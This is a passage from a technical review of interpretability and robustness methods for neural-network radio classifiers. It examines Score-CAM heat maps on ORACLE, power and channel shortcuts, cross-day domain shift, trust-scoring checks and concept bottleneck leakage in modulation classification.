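They adapted Score-CAM, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed for photographs. *Score-CAM* showed that Grad-CAM's gradient weights can mislead. One example compared three filters on a picture of a dog. The filter with the largest weight responded to the head, but keeping only the region it marked raised the score for "dog" less than keeping the region marked by either of the others. Score-CAM weights each filter by this rise in score instead of by gradients.

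In the version for radio, the program records the output of each filter in a chosen layer and stretches it to 128 values. It rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the slice by them, which keeps the parts where the filter was active and suppresses the rest. It then runs the masked slice through the network and notes the score for the radio in question. If S(k) is the score with filter k's mask, the filter's weight is

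w(k) = exp(S(k)) / Σⱼ exp(S(j))

The program then combines the filters into a map with the same formula as Grad-CAM. If there are two filters and their masked slices score 3 and 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the map mostly follows the first filter. The method also subtracts the score for a blank input from every S(k), but this doesn't change the weights because the subtracted number is the same for every filter and cancels out in the formula for the weights.

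The frequency version splits the slice into 128 narrow frequency bands, each about 39 kHz wide. It removes one band, converts the rest back into samples, and measures how much the radio's score changes. The formula uses the absolute value of the change, so a band that counts against the label can look as important as one that supports it.

Trudeau and Chowdhury first tried both maps where they knew what to expect. For a recording of noise followed by a Wi-Fi packet, the time map was dark over the noise and bright over the packet. The frequency map highlighted the packet's band but not the neighboring frequencies, which held only noise.

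Both maps showed little emphasis on the preamble, the sequence at the start of each packet. Because the preamble is identical in every transmission, hardware differences should be easy to compare there, and other researchers have used it to identify radios. The preamble also has lower power than the rest of the packet, and Trudeau and Chowdhury interpreted this low emphasis as another sign that ORACLE relied on power.

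That reading is open to doubt because the time version of Score-CAM itself favors strong parts of a signal. A filter's output usually grows with the amplitude of its input. Masking also removes power from the slice, and a mask that keeps the strong samples removes the least. A network that relied on power would respond to the drop in total power no matter which moments were masked, and the map would wrongly show this as a response to particular moments. The frequency map has less of this problem, since removing one band of 128 removes less than 1 percent of the power if the bands are equally strong.

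### Three strengths of noise

Trudeau and Chowdhury then took a signal from device 3, replaced part of it with noise, and changed only the strength of the noise.

The audit first used noise much weaker than the signal, the most common situation in practice. The network rarely named device 3 in the replaced part and usually named it elsewhere. The heat map was dark over the noise and bright over the signal. An engineer who stopped here would have concluded that the network was working properly.

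Next they raised the noise to the same power as the signal. The network still rarely labeled the noise as device 3, but the heat map now showed activity over it, so some internal features were responding to an input that contained no transmission. A test that counted only final labels would have given little sign of this. Trudeau and Chowdhury hypothesized that the network had learned features tied to specific power levels.

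To test it, they set the noise to the power of device 0, and the network classified the noise as device 0. They got the same result on 100 randomly selected inputs. In the main text, they describe this step as changing the power of the original slice, which would be a different and more revealing experiment. But according to the caption to the results, noise replaced the signal, and their conclusion is about random inputs.

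According to the paper's abstract, the network accepted noise as a legitimate signal 99.7 percent of the time, which is also its accuracy on undistorted slices. The two figures could match by chance, but a test on 100 inputs can only produce a whole percentage. Either the noise figure comes from a larger number of inputs, or it is the accuracy on undistorted slices repeated by mistake.

### How much the noise experiment proves

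ORACLE had no class for noise, so it had to label noise as one of the six radios. The experiment shows that power can decide the label when the input contains no other evidence, but not that power outweighs a hardware imperfection when both are present.

The results for devices 3 and 0 are also somewhat hard to reconcile. If the network simply identified devices by their power, it should have labeled noise at device 3's power as device 3, but it mostly didn't. Trudeau and Chowdhury distinguish between matching a signal's average power and matching the "specific power levels" of a device, which may explain the difference. But the network might instead assign any strong noise to device 0, whatever its exact power. To rule that out, an engineer would set noise to the power of each of the six radios in turn and check that the network labeled it as that radio every time. Trudeau and Chowdhury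 later write that imitating any of the devices worked, but the results they present in detail are for device 0.

The recordings suggest that power wasn't ORACLE's only cue. *End-to-End Radio Fingerprinting with Neural Networks* (Dreifuerst, Graff and colleagues, 2020) used the same group's published recordings, in which each radio transmits from eleven distances between 2 and 62 feet. The audit drew its slices from all the distances. In open air, power would vary by about 30 dB over that range. Six radios at eleven distances make 66 combinations, which would lie less than half a decibel apart on average. The measured power of a 128-sample slice of a noise-like Wi-Fi signal varies by about 0.4 dB between slices, so the power measurements of many combinations would overlap. A network that used only power could hardly have reached 99.7 percent.

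ORACLE therefore probably combined power with something else, possibly a hardware imperfection or the pattern of echoes at each distance. The caption to the audit's results goes further and suggests that power was "the dominant feature learned".

### What a noise class repairs

As a remedy, Trudeau and Chowdhury retrained the network with a seventh class, "noise", made up of pure noise at a range of power levels. Afterwards, the network classified noise at device 0's power as noise, and the share it misclassified as a radio fell below 1 percent.

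This is a real improvement because a receiver spends much of its time listening to empty channels. An identifier that classifies noise as a particular radio whenever the noise reaches a certain level would raise constant false alarms, and an attacker could imitate a trusted radio with a noise generator.

The added class also means that power alone no longer predicts the label "device 0", since some training examples with that power are now noise. But the network can solve this by learning to separate Wi-Fi from noise, which doesn't help to tell the six radios apart because they all send Wi-Fi. Power still distinguishes the radios as well as before, because their recordings haven't changed. The network could first detect that a slice contains Wi-Fi and then use the power to identify the radio.

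Trudeau and Chowdhury write that the new class improves "generalization and robustness". Their evidence supports this for noise. They do not report repeating the path loss test on the retrained network, so the effect on real radios at unfamiliar power levels is unknown.

### Giving one radio another's power

The missing test is simple. An engineer takes a real slice from device 3, with average power P₃, and rescales it to device 0's average power, P₀:

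x′ = x √(P₀/P₃)

If device 0's signal is four times as powerful as device 3's, scaling device 3's signal to match doubles every sample. The SNR, phase, frequency offset and IQ imbalance stay the same. The IQ imbalance is unaffected because the scaling multiplies μ and ν by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The scaled signal therefore has the hardware characteristics of device 3 but the power of device 0.

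If the network still outputs "device 3", power doesn't decide between these two radios. If it switches to "device 0", power outweighs everything else in the slice. A switch to a third radio would suggest that the network has learned particular combinations of power and other cues. Six radios give 30 ordered pairs, so with 1,000 slices per pair the test needs 30,000 runs of a small network and no new recordings.

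The engineer should compare slices recorded at the same distance, since each radio's power differs at every distance. As a control, the engineer could rescale a slice from device 3 to that device's power at another distance. If that also changed the label, the network would be associating power with the place as well as the radio.

Engineers can also remove the cue before training by dividing each slice by its root mean square (the square root of its average power), which gives all slices the same power. A network with this step automatically passes the rescaling test because x and x′ become identical before they reach the first layer. *Towards Receiver-Agnostic and Collaborative Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2022) calls this a standard step, meant to stop networks from classifying devices by received power. *Multi-Channel Attentive Feature Fusion for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*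 (2023) also includes it because energy depends on distance and the channel.

Normalization may discard some real hardware information, because transmitters of the same model can differ slightly in output power. This loss is small when the transmitter's distance from the receiver is unknown. The larger limitation is that normalization leaves other shortcuts in place. After Dreifuerst and colleagues normalized every window of the ORACLE recordings, a network could still identify which of the eleven distances a signal came from with more than 98 percent accuracy. Their radio identifier was over 95 percent accurate on the run it had trained on, but under 25 percent accurate on a second run made minutes later.

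In an earlier study, *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks*, Gopalakrishnan, Cekic and Madhow (2019) found a different shortcut. They report that their network "cheats when it can" by reading the identity number that a transmitter sends in its message. Normalizing the power would not prevent this.

### T-PRIME and the same noise

Trudeau and Chowdhury repeated the noise experiment on T-PRIME, which identifies a signal's Wi-Fi standard instead of the individual radio that sent it. *T-PRIME* (Belgiovine, Groen and colleagues, 2024) describes the model as a transformer that works directly on IQ samples. The larger version takes 8,192 samples at a time and chooses among 802.11b, g, n and ax.

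The classifier always assigned noise to class 0, whichever standard's power the noise was set to match. Trudeau and Chowdhury suggest that this is the class most like noise. They identify it as 802.11g, which sends data on many narrow carriers at once, and the sum of many such carriers resembles Gaussian noise. The explanation is plausible but uncertain. The default class list in the code published with *T-PRIME* begins with 802.11ax, so class 0 may be that standard instead. 802.11ax and 802.11n also use many carriers, and only 802.11b does not.

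Preprocessing might also explain why T-PRIME's result differed from ORACLE's. T-PRIME has an optional step that normalizes power. If it was on, noise at every power level would have reached the network at the same power, so the label could not have changed with the original power. The audit doesn't specify whether the step was on. T-PRIME's result therefore isn't good evidence that a transformer, or the task of naming a standard, makes a network less prone to rely on power.

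Belgiovine and colleagues had themselves measured how much power affects T-PRIME. They trained it on real transmissions from several rooms, then tested it on new ones at four transmitter settings.

| Transmitter power | Accuracy without normalization | Accuracy with normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dBm | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| 20 dBm | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 10 dBm | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| 0 dBm | 52.5% | 92.8% |

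Turning a transmitter down lowers both the signal level and the SNR, so the left-hand column alone can't separate their effects. Normalization restores the level but not the SNR, so the right-hand column shows how much of the loss is due to level. At 0 dBm, normalization recovers 40 of the 45 percentage points lost, so most of the failure came from the change in level rather than from noise. This comparison is the closest in this work to the rescaling test, but it measures accuracy and doesn't show whether the network mislabeled one standard as another.

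The audit also examined T-PRIME's internal values with t-SNE plots. As the SNR fell to 0 dB, the clusters for the four standards moved but roughly kept their shapes. At −20 dB they merged into one cluster that resembled the one for noise. Large frequency offsets, like those of a signal on a neighboring Wi-Fi channel 5 MHz away, moved the clusters in similar ways. Trudeau and Chowdhury infer that training on distorted signals could correct moderate distortions, since the network still separates the classes. The idea is reasonable, but they did not retrain the network to test it, and t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve the distances between clusters.

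### The map and the substitution

The heat map was most useful for showing unexpected activity over noise with the same power as the signal. The final labels mostly hid this partial response, and seeing it prompted the experiment with device 0. The map could not have identified power as the cause, because power has no position for a map to mark. The distortion tests had pointed to power before anyone drew a map, so an engineer might have run the same experiment without one.

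The substitution provided the stronger evidence. Trudeau and Chowdhury gave an input the signal power of a chosen radio and correctly predicted the resulting label. This tested a prediction that could have failed, and nobody had to judge whether a picture looked sensible. The method works for any property that an engineer can transfer from one signal to another, including frequency offset and IQ imbalance, but the engineer has to think of the property first. Substituting power would not reveal whether ORACLE also relied on echoes.

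*ORACLE* (Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues, 2018) had already substituted IQ imbalance and DC offset, though for a different purpose. The researchers connected a single radio to the receiver by cable, used software to give it a series of artificial imperfections, and trained a network to tell them apart. Since every class came from the same radio over the same cable, the network could not use distance or echoes as a shortcut. The researchers then assigned the imperfections to sixteen different radios and transmitted over the air in two places. The network identified more than 99.5 percent of the signals correctly, compared with 36 percent for radios without added imperfections.

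In that design, the engineers know which cue the network uses because they had each transmitter add an imperfection to its signal. The imperfections cause more transmission errors, which the engineers limited to one bit in 10,000. The method also requires control of every transmitter, so it can't be used to identify an unknown or hostile radio.

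## Transmitter identifiers tested on other days, receivers and places

A radio's hardware hardly changes from one day or room to the next, so a network that identifies transmitters by their hardware should stay accurate when the day, receiver or location changes. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the network depended on something else. This test requires only a second set of recordings, so engineers can run it without a heat map or access to the network's internal values. Dreifuerst and colleagues found that their identifier failed on recordings made just minutes later.

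### How a place can stand in for a radio

At each frequency f, the signal that arrives at a receiver is

Y(f) = H(f) X(f)

X is the signal the transmitter sent, including its hardware imperfections, and H is the effect of the channel. Echoes strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, depending on how they line up with the direct signal. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is about 12 centimeters, so an echo that reinforces the direct signal will cancel it if the echo's path grows by 6 centimeters.

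Suppose an engineer records radio 1 at one desk and radio 2 at another. Every training example from radio 1 then contains the channel H₁, and every one from radio 2 contains H₂. The channel predicts the label perfectly, and it usually changes the signal far more than a hardware imperfection does. Recording both radios at the same desk doesn't fully solve the problem, because the channel changes if someone moves a chair between recordings.

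*WiSig* (2021), which presents a large collection of Wi-Fi recordings, points out that the receiver adds its own imperfections to the signal. If one receiver records every radio, its imperfections can't reveal which radio is transmitting. But the network learns each radio's signal as that receiver records it, and may fail with a different one.

Cekic, Gopalakrishnan and Madhow (2020), in *Wireless Fingerprinting via Deep Learning*, isolated the effect of the channel. They started with clean recordings of nineteen commercial Wi-Fi devices, which a network identified with 99.6 percent accuracy. They then gave each device a simulated seven-path channel, kept it fixed for one "day", and replaced it for the next. A network trained on one day scored 98 percent on that day and 5.8 percent on the next, when guessing would score 5.3 percent. Only the channel had changed, so it must have caused the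 drop.

The obvious remedy is to multiply the training signals by many random channels, so that no single channel predicts a label. If G is a random channel, the network then trains on

G(f) H₁(f) X(f)

Where H₁ is zero, the product is zero whatever G is, so the gaps that the original room left in radio 1's spectrum remain in every altered copy. Random channels helped most when the original recordings were already varied. With them, Cekic and colleagues reached 47.8 percent after training on one simulated day, 71.8 percent after two and 97.7 percent after ten.

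### The first large measurements

In 2020, Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues tested the same effect on real transmissions in *Exposing the Fingerprint*. They used twenty software-defined radios with identical radio circuitry, all sending the same Wi-Fi frame. They also used Wi-Fi recordings from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA's radio machine learning program asked teams to recognize transmitters by their hardware imperfections.

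Many of the tests used equalized signals. To equalize a signal, the receiver estimates the channel from a known sequence at the start of each packet and divides the signal by that estimate.

| Recordings | Accuracy, same day | Accuracy, another day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 radios, each with its own antenna, equalized | Nearly 100% | About 5% |
| 20 radios sharing one antenna, equalized | 83.5% | 8.7% |
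| 20 radios sharing one cable, equalized | 87.4% | 29.7% |
| DARPA Wi-Fi, unequalized | 44.1% | 1.3% |
| DARPA Wi-Fi, equalized | 30.8% | 17.5% |

For twenty radios, guessing scores 5 percent. Al-Shawabka and colleagues concluded that the network had told the radios apart by their channels.

The DARPA rows support this conclusion better than the falls in accuracy do on their own. Equalizing the signals lowered accuracy on the same day and raised it on another day, which is what should happen when engineers remove a cue that is useful on one day and misleading on another. The size of the fall is less certain, because the test on another day was easier, with 50 devices instead of 100. On equalized signals, a smaller network in the same experiment rose from 21.0 percent accuracy on the same day to 23.2 percent on another day.

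Accuracy still fell by 58 percentage points overnight when the team connected every radio with the same cable, which has no room echoes. The team reads this smaller fall as a sign that the network learned more about the hardware when the channel was constant, but something other than the room must have changed between the two days.

### Switching the radios off and on

AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, suspected that the missing cause was turning the radios off and on. They cabled six radios of the same model to a receiver, one at a time. In the first experiment they made thirteen rounds of five-minute recordings over three days and restarted the transmitter and receiver after every recording. A network trained on some rounds and tested on another averaged between 30 and 60 percent accuracy.

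In the second experiment, the researchers recorded each radio for three days without a restart. A network trained on some parts of these recordings misclassified only about 1 percent of the samples from other parts. The researchers concluded that restarting the radios was a major cause of the drops in accuracy that others had blamed on the channel. They think a restart may change internal settings of a software-defined radio. They note that the 2020 study includes no details about restarts, so its cable result could have the same cause.

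Besides the restart, the two experiments differed in sampling rate, which was about a quarter as high in the second. Because the transmitter and receiver restarted together, the comparison can't show which of them changed.

The near-perfect score over three days is also weaker evidence for a fingerprint than it looks. Each radio had one continuous recording, so the label "radio 3" also labeled a single session. A network that recognized the settings the receiver started with would have scored just as well. To check, an engineer could record one radio twice, with a restart in between, and train a network to tell the two recordings apart. If it did this as easily as with two different radios, the network would be identifying sessions.

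AlHazbi and colleagues trained a network that could still identify radios after a restart. They plotted 100,000 samples at a time on the constellation diagram, counted how many fell in each small tile, and gave the network the resulting image. After training on five rounds over the cable, it was more than 90 percent accurate on a round not used in training, compared with about 35 percent for raw samples. Since the cable was the same and the session was new, the network most likely relied on a lasting property of the radios. For transmissions between two rooms of a house, average accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, depending on the number of training rounds.

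### Relying on a cue or merely failing to tolerate it

Accuracy may fall after a change in test conditions because the network used the changed property to tell the radios apart, or because it used real hardware differences that it could detect only under the original conditions. Both can produce the same score.

In one example, Cekic and colleagues shifted the frequency of their training signals by either +20 or −20 parts per million, chosen at random, so the shift carried no information about the device. The network scored 99.3 percent on signals with those two shifts and 3.3 percent on signals with none. Accuracy can therefore collapse when a signal property changes, even if that property couldn't have identified the device. So an overnight fall to 9 percent could come from a network that had learned hardware imperfections but couldn't recognize them through a new channel. Engineers can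 also design networks to ignore frequency shifts.

The errors can help separate the two cases. An engineer could train a network with radio A at one desk and radio B at another, then swap the radios. If the network labels A's signals as B, it is identifying the desk. If its errors are spread across many labels, it probably can't handle the new combination of radio and desk.

Stable accuracy can also mislead, because a network may rely on a shortcut that stays the same across days, locations and receivers. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' network, for example, relied on the identity number that the radio transmits. Such a network would pass all of these tests, but an attacker could fool it by copying the number.

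### Source and target conditions

More recent work calls the same problem "domain shift". The source domain is the conditions in the training recordings, and the target domain is conditions that the engineers kept out of training, with the same radios in both. *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares source and target accuracy on six datasets. It uses ResNet-18, adapted to IQ samples, as one of several baselines for its own method.

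| Dataset | What changes | Guessing | ResNet-18, source | ResNet-18, target | New method, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORACLE | Distance | 6% | 76% | 7% | 18% |
| WiSig | Day | 1% | 96% | 66% | 76% |
| CORES | Day | 2% | 99% | 79% | 88% |
| NetSTAR | Day | 4% | 89% | 10% | 24% |
| LoRa | Location | 10% | 58% | 2% | 20% |
| Bluetooth | Location | 11% | 82% | 70% | 79% |

On the ORACLE recordings, the network's accuracy falls nearly to chance at distances it wasn't trained on. Received power changes with distance, and Trudeau and Chowdhury had found a network relying on power in these recordings. But echoes also change with distance, so the drop in accuracy could come from either or both.

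The WiSig result is much better. Random guessing among 130 Wi-Fi cards would be right less than 1 percent of the time, so 66 percent shows that the network had learned something that lasted from one day to the next. That could be the cards' hardware, but it could also be partly their location if they stayed in the same places for all four days. Zhao and colleagues used a single WiSig receiver, so their result doesn't show how well the network would do with another.

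The LoRa score of 2 percent, for ten long-range, low-power radios, is lower than expected from guessing. This could happen by chance, without the network systematically mistaking one radio for another because of its location. All the signals from one radio at one location resemble each other, so a network that can't identify the radio may give most of them the same label. If that label were random for each of the ten radios, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten were wrong.

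One labeled example of each radio from the target domain raised the new method's accuracy on ORACLE from 18 to 74 percent. An engineer who moves a receiver could therefore collect a few labeled signals instead of retraining the network. But the improvement is weak evidence that the network had learned hardware features, because the labeled examples and the test signals come from the same new distance, and the network could match them by their channel.

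### What a shapelet shows

The new method has two branches. One passes the signal through GPT-2, a language model trained on text, with nearly all of its internal numbers frozen. The other uses shapelets, which are short patterns of IQ samples that the network learns during training. There are thirteen, each 8, 16 or 32 samples long, and the network compares each one with every position in a 256-sample signal. If d(j) is the distance between a shapelet and the signal at position j, the shapelet's activation is

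a = −Σⱼ w(j) d(j), where w(j) = exp(−d(j)) / Σᵢ exp(−d(i))

Close matches get more weight, and an activation nearer zero means a better match. An engineer can plot the shapelet over the part of the signal it fits best to see what the network compared.

The activation can depend mostly on positions that the plot doesn't show. An 8-sample shapelet has 249 possible positions. If the best match is at distance 1 and the other 248 are all at distance 3, the formula gives the best match only 3 percent of the weight. The GPT-2 branch also contributes to every decision, and the shapelets don't explain what it does.

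To test their explanations, Zhao and colleagues masked the part of the signal that matched the most active shapelet. On every dataset they tried, this reduced accuracy more than masking a random part of the same length. The matched parts, which they call "decision-critical evidence", therefore matter more than average. However, masking doesn't show whether a part matters because of amplifier distortion or an echo.

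On CORES, another collection of Wi-Fi recordings, most shapelets matched the I component and few matched Q. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough for I alone. The preference for I may instead reflect how someone aligned the phase of the recordings. A received signal normally has an arbitrary phase, and a quarter-turn shift would move the same pattern from I to Q.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't connected the shapelets to physical imperfections such as clock offsets or nonlinear hardware. Artificial imperfections, like those ORACLE added in software, would allow a direct test. An engineer could vary only the IQ imbalance of one transmitter and see which shapelets respond.

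### From average accuracy to confidence in one output

Even a careful test on other days measures only an identifier's average performance, but an operator has to decide whether to believe a single output, often without knowing how much conditions have changed since training.

*Demonstrating confidence in RF machine learning systems* (Judah and Kuzdeba, 2024) builds on RiftNet, a deep learning classifier for radio signals, and studies incorrect labels in the training data, the uncertainty of the network's outputs, and calibration for modulation recognition. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 900 of 1,000 outputs at 90 percent confidence should be correct.

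Calibration supports an argument about risk, because an engineer can tell an operator how far to trust an output without knowing which feature produced it, and the operator can ignore outputs below a chosen confidence level. But engineers have to measure calibration on a particular set of recordings, and confidence may not match accuracy on others. A network that has learned to recognize a desk instead of the radio on it may be just as confident when a different radio transmits from there.

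### Four checks on a frozen classifier

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustAgent-RFF*, trained six kinds of network on five datasets and found that accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 percentage points from source data to target data. Many of the wrong answers came with high confidence. On the ORACLE dataset, 83.9 percent of the outputs with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

Their proposal leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second system that accepts, rejects or defers each output. It uses four diagnostics:

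- Counterfactual stability is the share of 20 slightly altered copies of the signal that get the same label. The alterations include noise, rotation and changes in amplitude.
- Prototype consistency measures how close the classifier's internal values are to the average for training signals from the radio it named.
- Domain similarity uses a separate network, trained to recognize recording conditions, to measure how close the signal is to the nearest known condition.
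- Signal quality compares simple statistics, such as power and the balance between I and Q, with those of the training signals.

A formula combines the diagnostic results with the classifier's confidence to give a trust score. The team set the formula and its thresholds using only source recordings. A small language model chooses which diagnostic to run next, but it never receives the signal or calculates the score.

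The table covers outputs with at least 90 percent confidence on target recordings.

| Dataset | Share wrong before the checks | Share of outputs accepted | Share wrong among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | 13.7% | 20.3% | 3.7% |
| LoRa | 51.9% | 99.3% | 50.4% |
| NetSTAR | 3.0% | 98.1% | 2.6% |
| ORACLE | 83.9% | 51.4% | 83.2% |
| WiSig | 45.4% | 28.4% | 22.2% |
| Average | 39.6% | 59.5% | 32.4% |

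The checks work best on WiSig and Bluetooth, but there they also withhold many correct outputs. Of 1,000 confident WiSig outputs, 454 are wrong. The system lets through only 63 of these, but it also withholds about 325 of the 546 correct ones. On Bluetooth it withholds about three quarters of the correct outputs. Withholding this many could be acceptable for a door lock that can fall back on a password, but much less so for a receiver that gets each transmission only once.

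On ORACLE, the system withholds 49 percent of the wrong outputs and 46 percent of the right ones, which is little better than withholding outputs at random. Liu and colleagues also report that ORACLE showed the largest improvement when they compared all six networks, which is hard to reconcile with the reduction of 0.7 percentage points in the table.

These results can't be attributed to the language model, because the published rules require any output with at least 80 percent confidence to go through all four diagnostics before the system can accept or reject it. The model can change only the order of the diagnostics, which doesn't affect the final score. Its choices save computation on less confident outputs.

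The NetSTAR results also depend heavily on the experiment. Liu and colleagues trained a one-dimensional ResNet that scored 45 percent on the source days and 44 percent on the target days. On the same dataset, also across days, Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-18 fell from 89 to 10 percent. The teams used different numbers of radios and may have chosen different recordings. Liu and colleagues trained for at most 50 passes through the data, and Zhao and colleagues for 200. Longer training may have led the second network to learn more about the particular days, but nobody has tested this. Any single fall in accuracy therefore depends on the dataset, the split and the training procedure together.

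Confident errors may pass the checks so often because both checks depend on the classifier's own features, so a shortcut in those features can make them wrong along with the classifier. Suppose radio A at a new distance produces nearly the same internal values as radio B did in training. The classifier labels the signal as B, the signal looks typical of B in the prototype check, and the stability score is high because small alterations don't change the label.

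The domain check uses a different network and could in principle catch the error. But the four new ORACLE distances, 14, 26, 38 and 44 feet, all lie between distances in the training set, so the new recordings may resemble the training recordings. A low domain score indicates that a signal is unusual, but Liu and colleagues state that it doesn't identify the physical cause of the shift. An engineer still has to find out whether the room, the receiver or the radio has changed.

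## A classifier that must name signal properties before it decides

Wong and McPherson (2021), in *Explainable Neural Network-based Modulation Classification via Concept Bottleneck Models*, built the explanation into the design of their classifier. It first outputs five properties of the signal, then names the modulation from those five numbers alone. With heat maps and tests on new recordings, engineers start with a finished network and try to work out what it relies on. Xiao and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its design lets people inspect directly how it decides, and Wong and McPherson claim this for their classifier.

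The design comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). One network turns the input into a short list of properties that people already have names for, called concepts. A second network predicts the label from this list alone. For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who disagrees with a concept value can correct it and rerun the second network. In a simulation of this, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale of 0 to 3.

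### From 128 samples to five numbers

The radio version takes 128 IQ samples. Four of its five outputs answer yes-or-no questions: whether the signal is analog, and whether its amplitude, phase and frequency carry the message. The fifth gives the order, which is the number of different symbols the transmitter can send. Wong and McPherson encode it as 1/log₂(order), or 0 for signals that have no order. Their definitions imply these correct values for eight of the nine classes (the ninth is plain noise):

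| Modulation | Analog | Amplitude | Phase | Frequency | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| QPSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8PSK | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 16QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 64QAM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| FSK | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A simulated QPSK signal has 4 or 8 samples per symbol, so the window holds 16 to 32 symbols. The simulator adds noise and a frequency offset of up to one rotation every 20 samples. The first network passes the samples through two layers of 96 filters and a layer of 384 values, and might output 0.02, 0.04, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.46, where the last value represents the order. The second network turns these into nine scores, with QPSK the highest. If the order had come out as 0.35, the second network would probably have chosen 8PSK, and an engineer could see that only the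 order was wrong.

The first network has 9.8 million parameters and the second has 5,129. Nearly all the processing therefore happens before the five values appear, in a convolutional network that is as hard to interpret as any other.

### Three ways to train the pair

In independent training, the first network learns to predict the five values from samples, and the second learns to name the modulation from the correct values. The engineer connects them only afterwards, so the second network has had no practice with the first one's mistakes. In sequential training, the engineer trains the first network, freezes it, and trains the second on its actual outputs. Joint training adjusts both at once to reduce a single total:

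total = 0.3 × label error + 0.14 × (sum of the five property errors)

Wong and McPherson compared all three with an ordinary network that goes straight from samples to a label. They trained the networks on signals between 0 and 20 dB and also tested them at −5 to −1 dB and 21 to 25 dB.

| Design | Accuracy, 0 to 20 dB | Accuracy outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.2% | 68.4% |
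| Independent | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| Sequential | 86.9% | 70.4% |
| Joint | 87.2% | 68.8% |

The bottleneck does not reduce accuracy here, which answers a common objection to explainable designs. The gains inside the training range are small. With 90,000 test signals, each score has a sampling error of about 0.1 percentage points, but retraining from different random starting values could also move the scores a little. Outside the range, the independent version leads by three points, possibly because its second network never adapted to the errors that the first one makes between 0 and 20 dB.

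The joint version was the most accurate within the range, but it had the least accurate property values. The independent version's order outputs formed separate peaks for orders 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64, while in the joint version 16 and 64 shared one peak, so an engineer could not use the order to tell 16QAM from 64QAM.

Under the formula for the order, this merger adds little error. The correct values for 16 and 64 are 0.25 and 0.17, and an output halfway between them has a squared error of only 0.0017. Merging orders 2 and 4 would produce 36 times as much. A coin flip between the labels 16QAM and 64QAM adds about 0.69 to the usual measure of label error. With the weights above, separating these labels reduces the joint training loss by more than 800 times as much as separating their order values.

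### Information hidden in the decimals

Joint training could separate the two labels without separating the orders, because the five outputs are decimals. An engineer would read both 0.03 and 0.06 on the analog output as "digital", but the second network could use the difference to choose between two modulations, which researchers call leakage.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues built x-ray models with one concept instead of ten. For one of these concepts, predicting severity from its true value gave a typical error of 0.80. An independently trained bottleneck had an error of 0.79, and a jointly trained one had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. The concept alone can't predict severity that well, so joint training must have added other information about severity to the model's single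 concept output.

Sequential training doesn't fully prevent this. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They trained one network to report whether each digit was a four and whether it was a five, froze it, and trained a second to tell odd digits from even ones using those two outputs. The correct answer to both questions was always no, so the second network should have been right 50 percent of the time. It was right 69 percent of the time because the first network's outputs varied with how closely a digit resembled a four or a five.

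Independent training is safer. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues state in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) that a model can't leak if engineers train its two parts independently and round every concept to yes or no. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that even a modest number of rounded concepts can together encode a good deal about the input. Wong and McPherson's independent version doesn't round its outputs, but its second network trained only on exact values, so it couldn't learn a code hidden in the decimals.

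The merged peak in the joint version doesn't prove leakage. A classifier that identified the other seven classes perfectly and guessed between 16QAM and 64QAM would score 88.9 percent, more than the joint version's 87.2. An engineer could check for leakage by first measuring the joint version's accuracy on strong 16QAM and 64QAM signals alone. If that is well above 50 percent, the engineer could round the yes-or-no outputs to 0 or 1 and give every signal in the merged peak the same order value. If accuracy then fell to 50 percent, that would show the classifier had been using the decimals to tell the two classes apart.

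*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test that would suit radio. The test shuffles the concept labels, but not the class labels, among the training examples and retrains the model. The concept labels then contain no information about the input, so a model that classifies by what the concepts mean should do no better than chance. With nine modulations, chance is 11 percent, and any higher accuracy would come from leakage.

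*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage matters so much, arguing that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense a leaky model is less interpretable. This argument is somewhat persuasive for x-rays, where ten findings may not cover everything relevant to severity, but less so for Wong and McPherson's classifier, whose five values are enough to tell all nine classes apart.

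That completeness causes a different problem. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the label y given the concepts c. The second is the uncertainty given both c and the network's unrounded outputs ĉ. If c stands for the correct values in the table above, it already determines the modulation, so both terms are zero and the formula gives zero leakage for any network.

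### Properties filled in from the name

Wong and McPherson assigned those values by modulation type instead of measuring each training signal's amplitude, phase or frequency, so all 10,000 QPSK signals in the training set have the same five values. In independent training, the second network's 90,000 examples therefore contain only nine different inputs, and a table with nine rows could do the same job.

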